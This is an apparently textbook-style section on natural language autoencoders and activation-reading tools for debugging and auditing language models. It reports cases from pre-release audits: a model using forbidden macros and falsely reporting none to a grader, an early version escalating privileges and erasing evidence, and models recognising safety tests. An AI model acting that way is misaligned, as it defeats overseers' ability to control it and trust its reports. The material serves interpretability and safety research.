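In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help explain faults nobody planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that used the parameter names "max" and "min" in a misleading way. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

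They collected many such cases and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. One version of the agent saw only the transcript. Others could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (the subject of the rest of this section), or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

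None of the tools improved the predictions in tests on two target models with three families of predictor. Their outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder's text stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The tools could only read activations. An agent that could also steer the model might have done better, but it would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. When debugging, though, it makes sense to run the experiment. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, cost about $1–2.

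These results suggest a comparison for each job before an engineer relies on a concept method:

| Job | Plain method to beat |
|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | A linear probe trained on the same labels |
| Change how the model answers | A better prompt, or fine-tuning on good examples |
| Explain one bad answer | Reading the transcript and editing the prompt |
| Find an unknown fault | Varied prompts and a search of the training data |

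### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations $h$ at one token and writes a text $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to reproduce $h$. The researchers train both to minimize the average of $\|h - AR(z)\|^2$, where $AR$ is the reconstructor, and report the fraction of variance explained,

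$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training from scratch failed because the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The verbalizer learned to write what sounds like a report of a model's thoughts before it learned to reconstruct anything, so the tone of its output is not evidence that the output is accurate.

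*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the text can still misdescribe what the activation does.

#### How the researchers checked the text

Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. If the two copies had developed a private code, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction.

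To test whether the text describes something the model uses, the researchers edited it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed every reference to the rabbit rhyme into one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

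In that test, the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem by using a prompt that asked for an odd number but revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction.

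Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether an NLA can show that a model recognizes a safety test when the model doesn't say so. Nobody can observe this recognition directly, so the researchers changed conditions that should make it more or less likely. Signs of recognition in the NLA's text were more common on tests than in real use, and became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested. They tended to become rarer when the test prompts were more realistic. The rates were 26% on a coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations. These are useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often the model recognizes a test. On a test about blackmail, the NLA's text contained fewer signs than the model's own written reasoning.

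The researchers also gave an NLA to an automated auditor in the game with the hidden objective. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the root cause in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. An SAE trained on the same general text did not help. The auditor's success is better evidence than that of the human teams because it couldn't search the data, though it still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer, as explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the reward models behind them.

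### Known errors in the text

NLA explanations regularly contain false statements about the text the model is reading. One explanation included the name of a Korean chronicle that didn't appear in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. An engineer can check claims about the input against the transcript, but she can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and they may be just as unreliable.

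In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used a reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. The reconstructor ranked a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) text for the right activation above texts for other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival text differed only in one false claim, it ranked the original higher just 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original text was true, so some comparisons may have set one false claim against another. The test also covered only one NLA.

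In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims in the text an NLA produced for Qwen3-8B by using a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. This worked when done briefly at the end of training, but doing it throughout training made the text vague, which also avoids false claims.

They also found that more training can make an NLA less useful. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the text revealed less about how the model solved mathematics problems. An engineer should therefore choose between versions of an NLA by testing them on a task similar to her own. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method helped much on one such task, telling whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. This fits Karvonen and colleagues'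 finding that the tools rarely reveal causes.

An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. If the fault appeared after fine-tuning, the engineer may be able to focus on what changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference in activations between fine-tuned models and their originals. Each fine-tuned model concealed a secret word, and the method recovered most of the words.

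### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in several audits of new models. The most complete case concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, it switched to Russian. The NLA text referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

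The early references made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the cause because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right, although they do not report whether removing the examples stopped the fault.

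In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and the researchers confirmed this with a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

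Claims about motives are harder to confirm. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA text described this as a way to mislead a grader. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the model's system card also describes an early version that exploited a weakness to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence, which the NLA text described as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases, the transcript shows the suspicious action. The NLA text adds a motive, but a reader might well have guessed the same one from the transcript alone.

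According to Bazzani and Mossing, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. The NLA's claim about the grader adds information that isn't in the transcript, so a reader can't use the transcript to check it. An engineer could test the claim by stating in the prompt that nobody will grade the answer and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.
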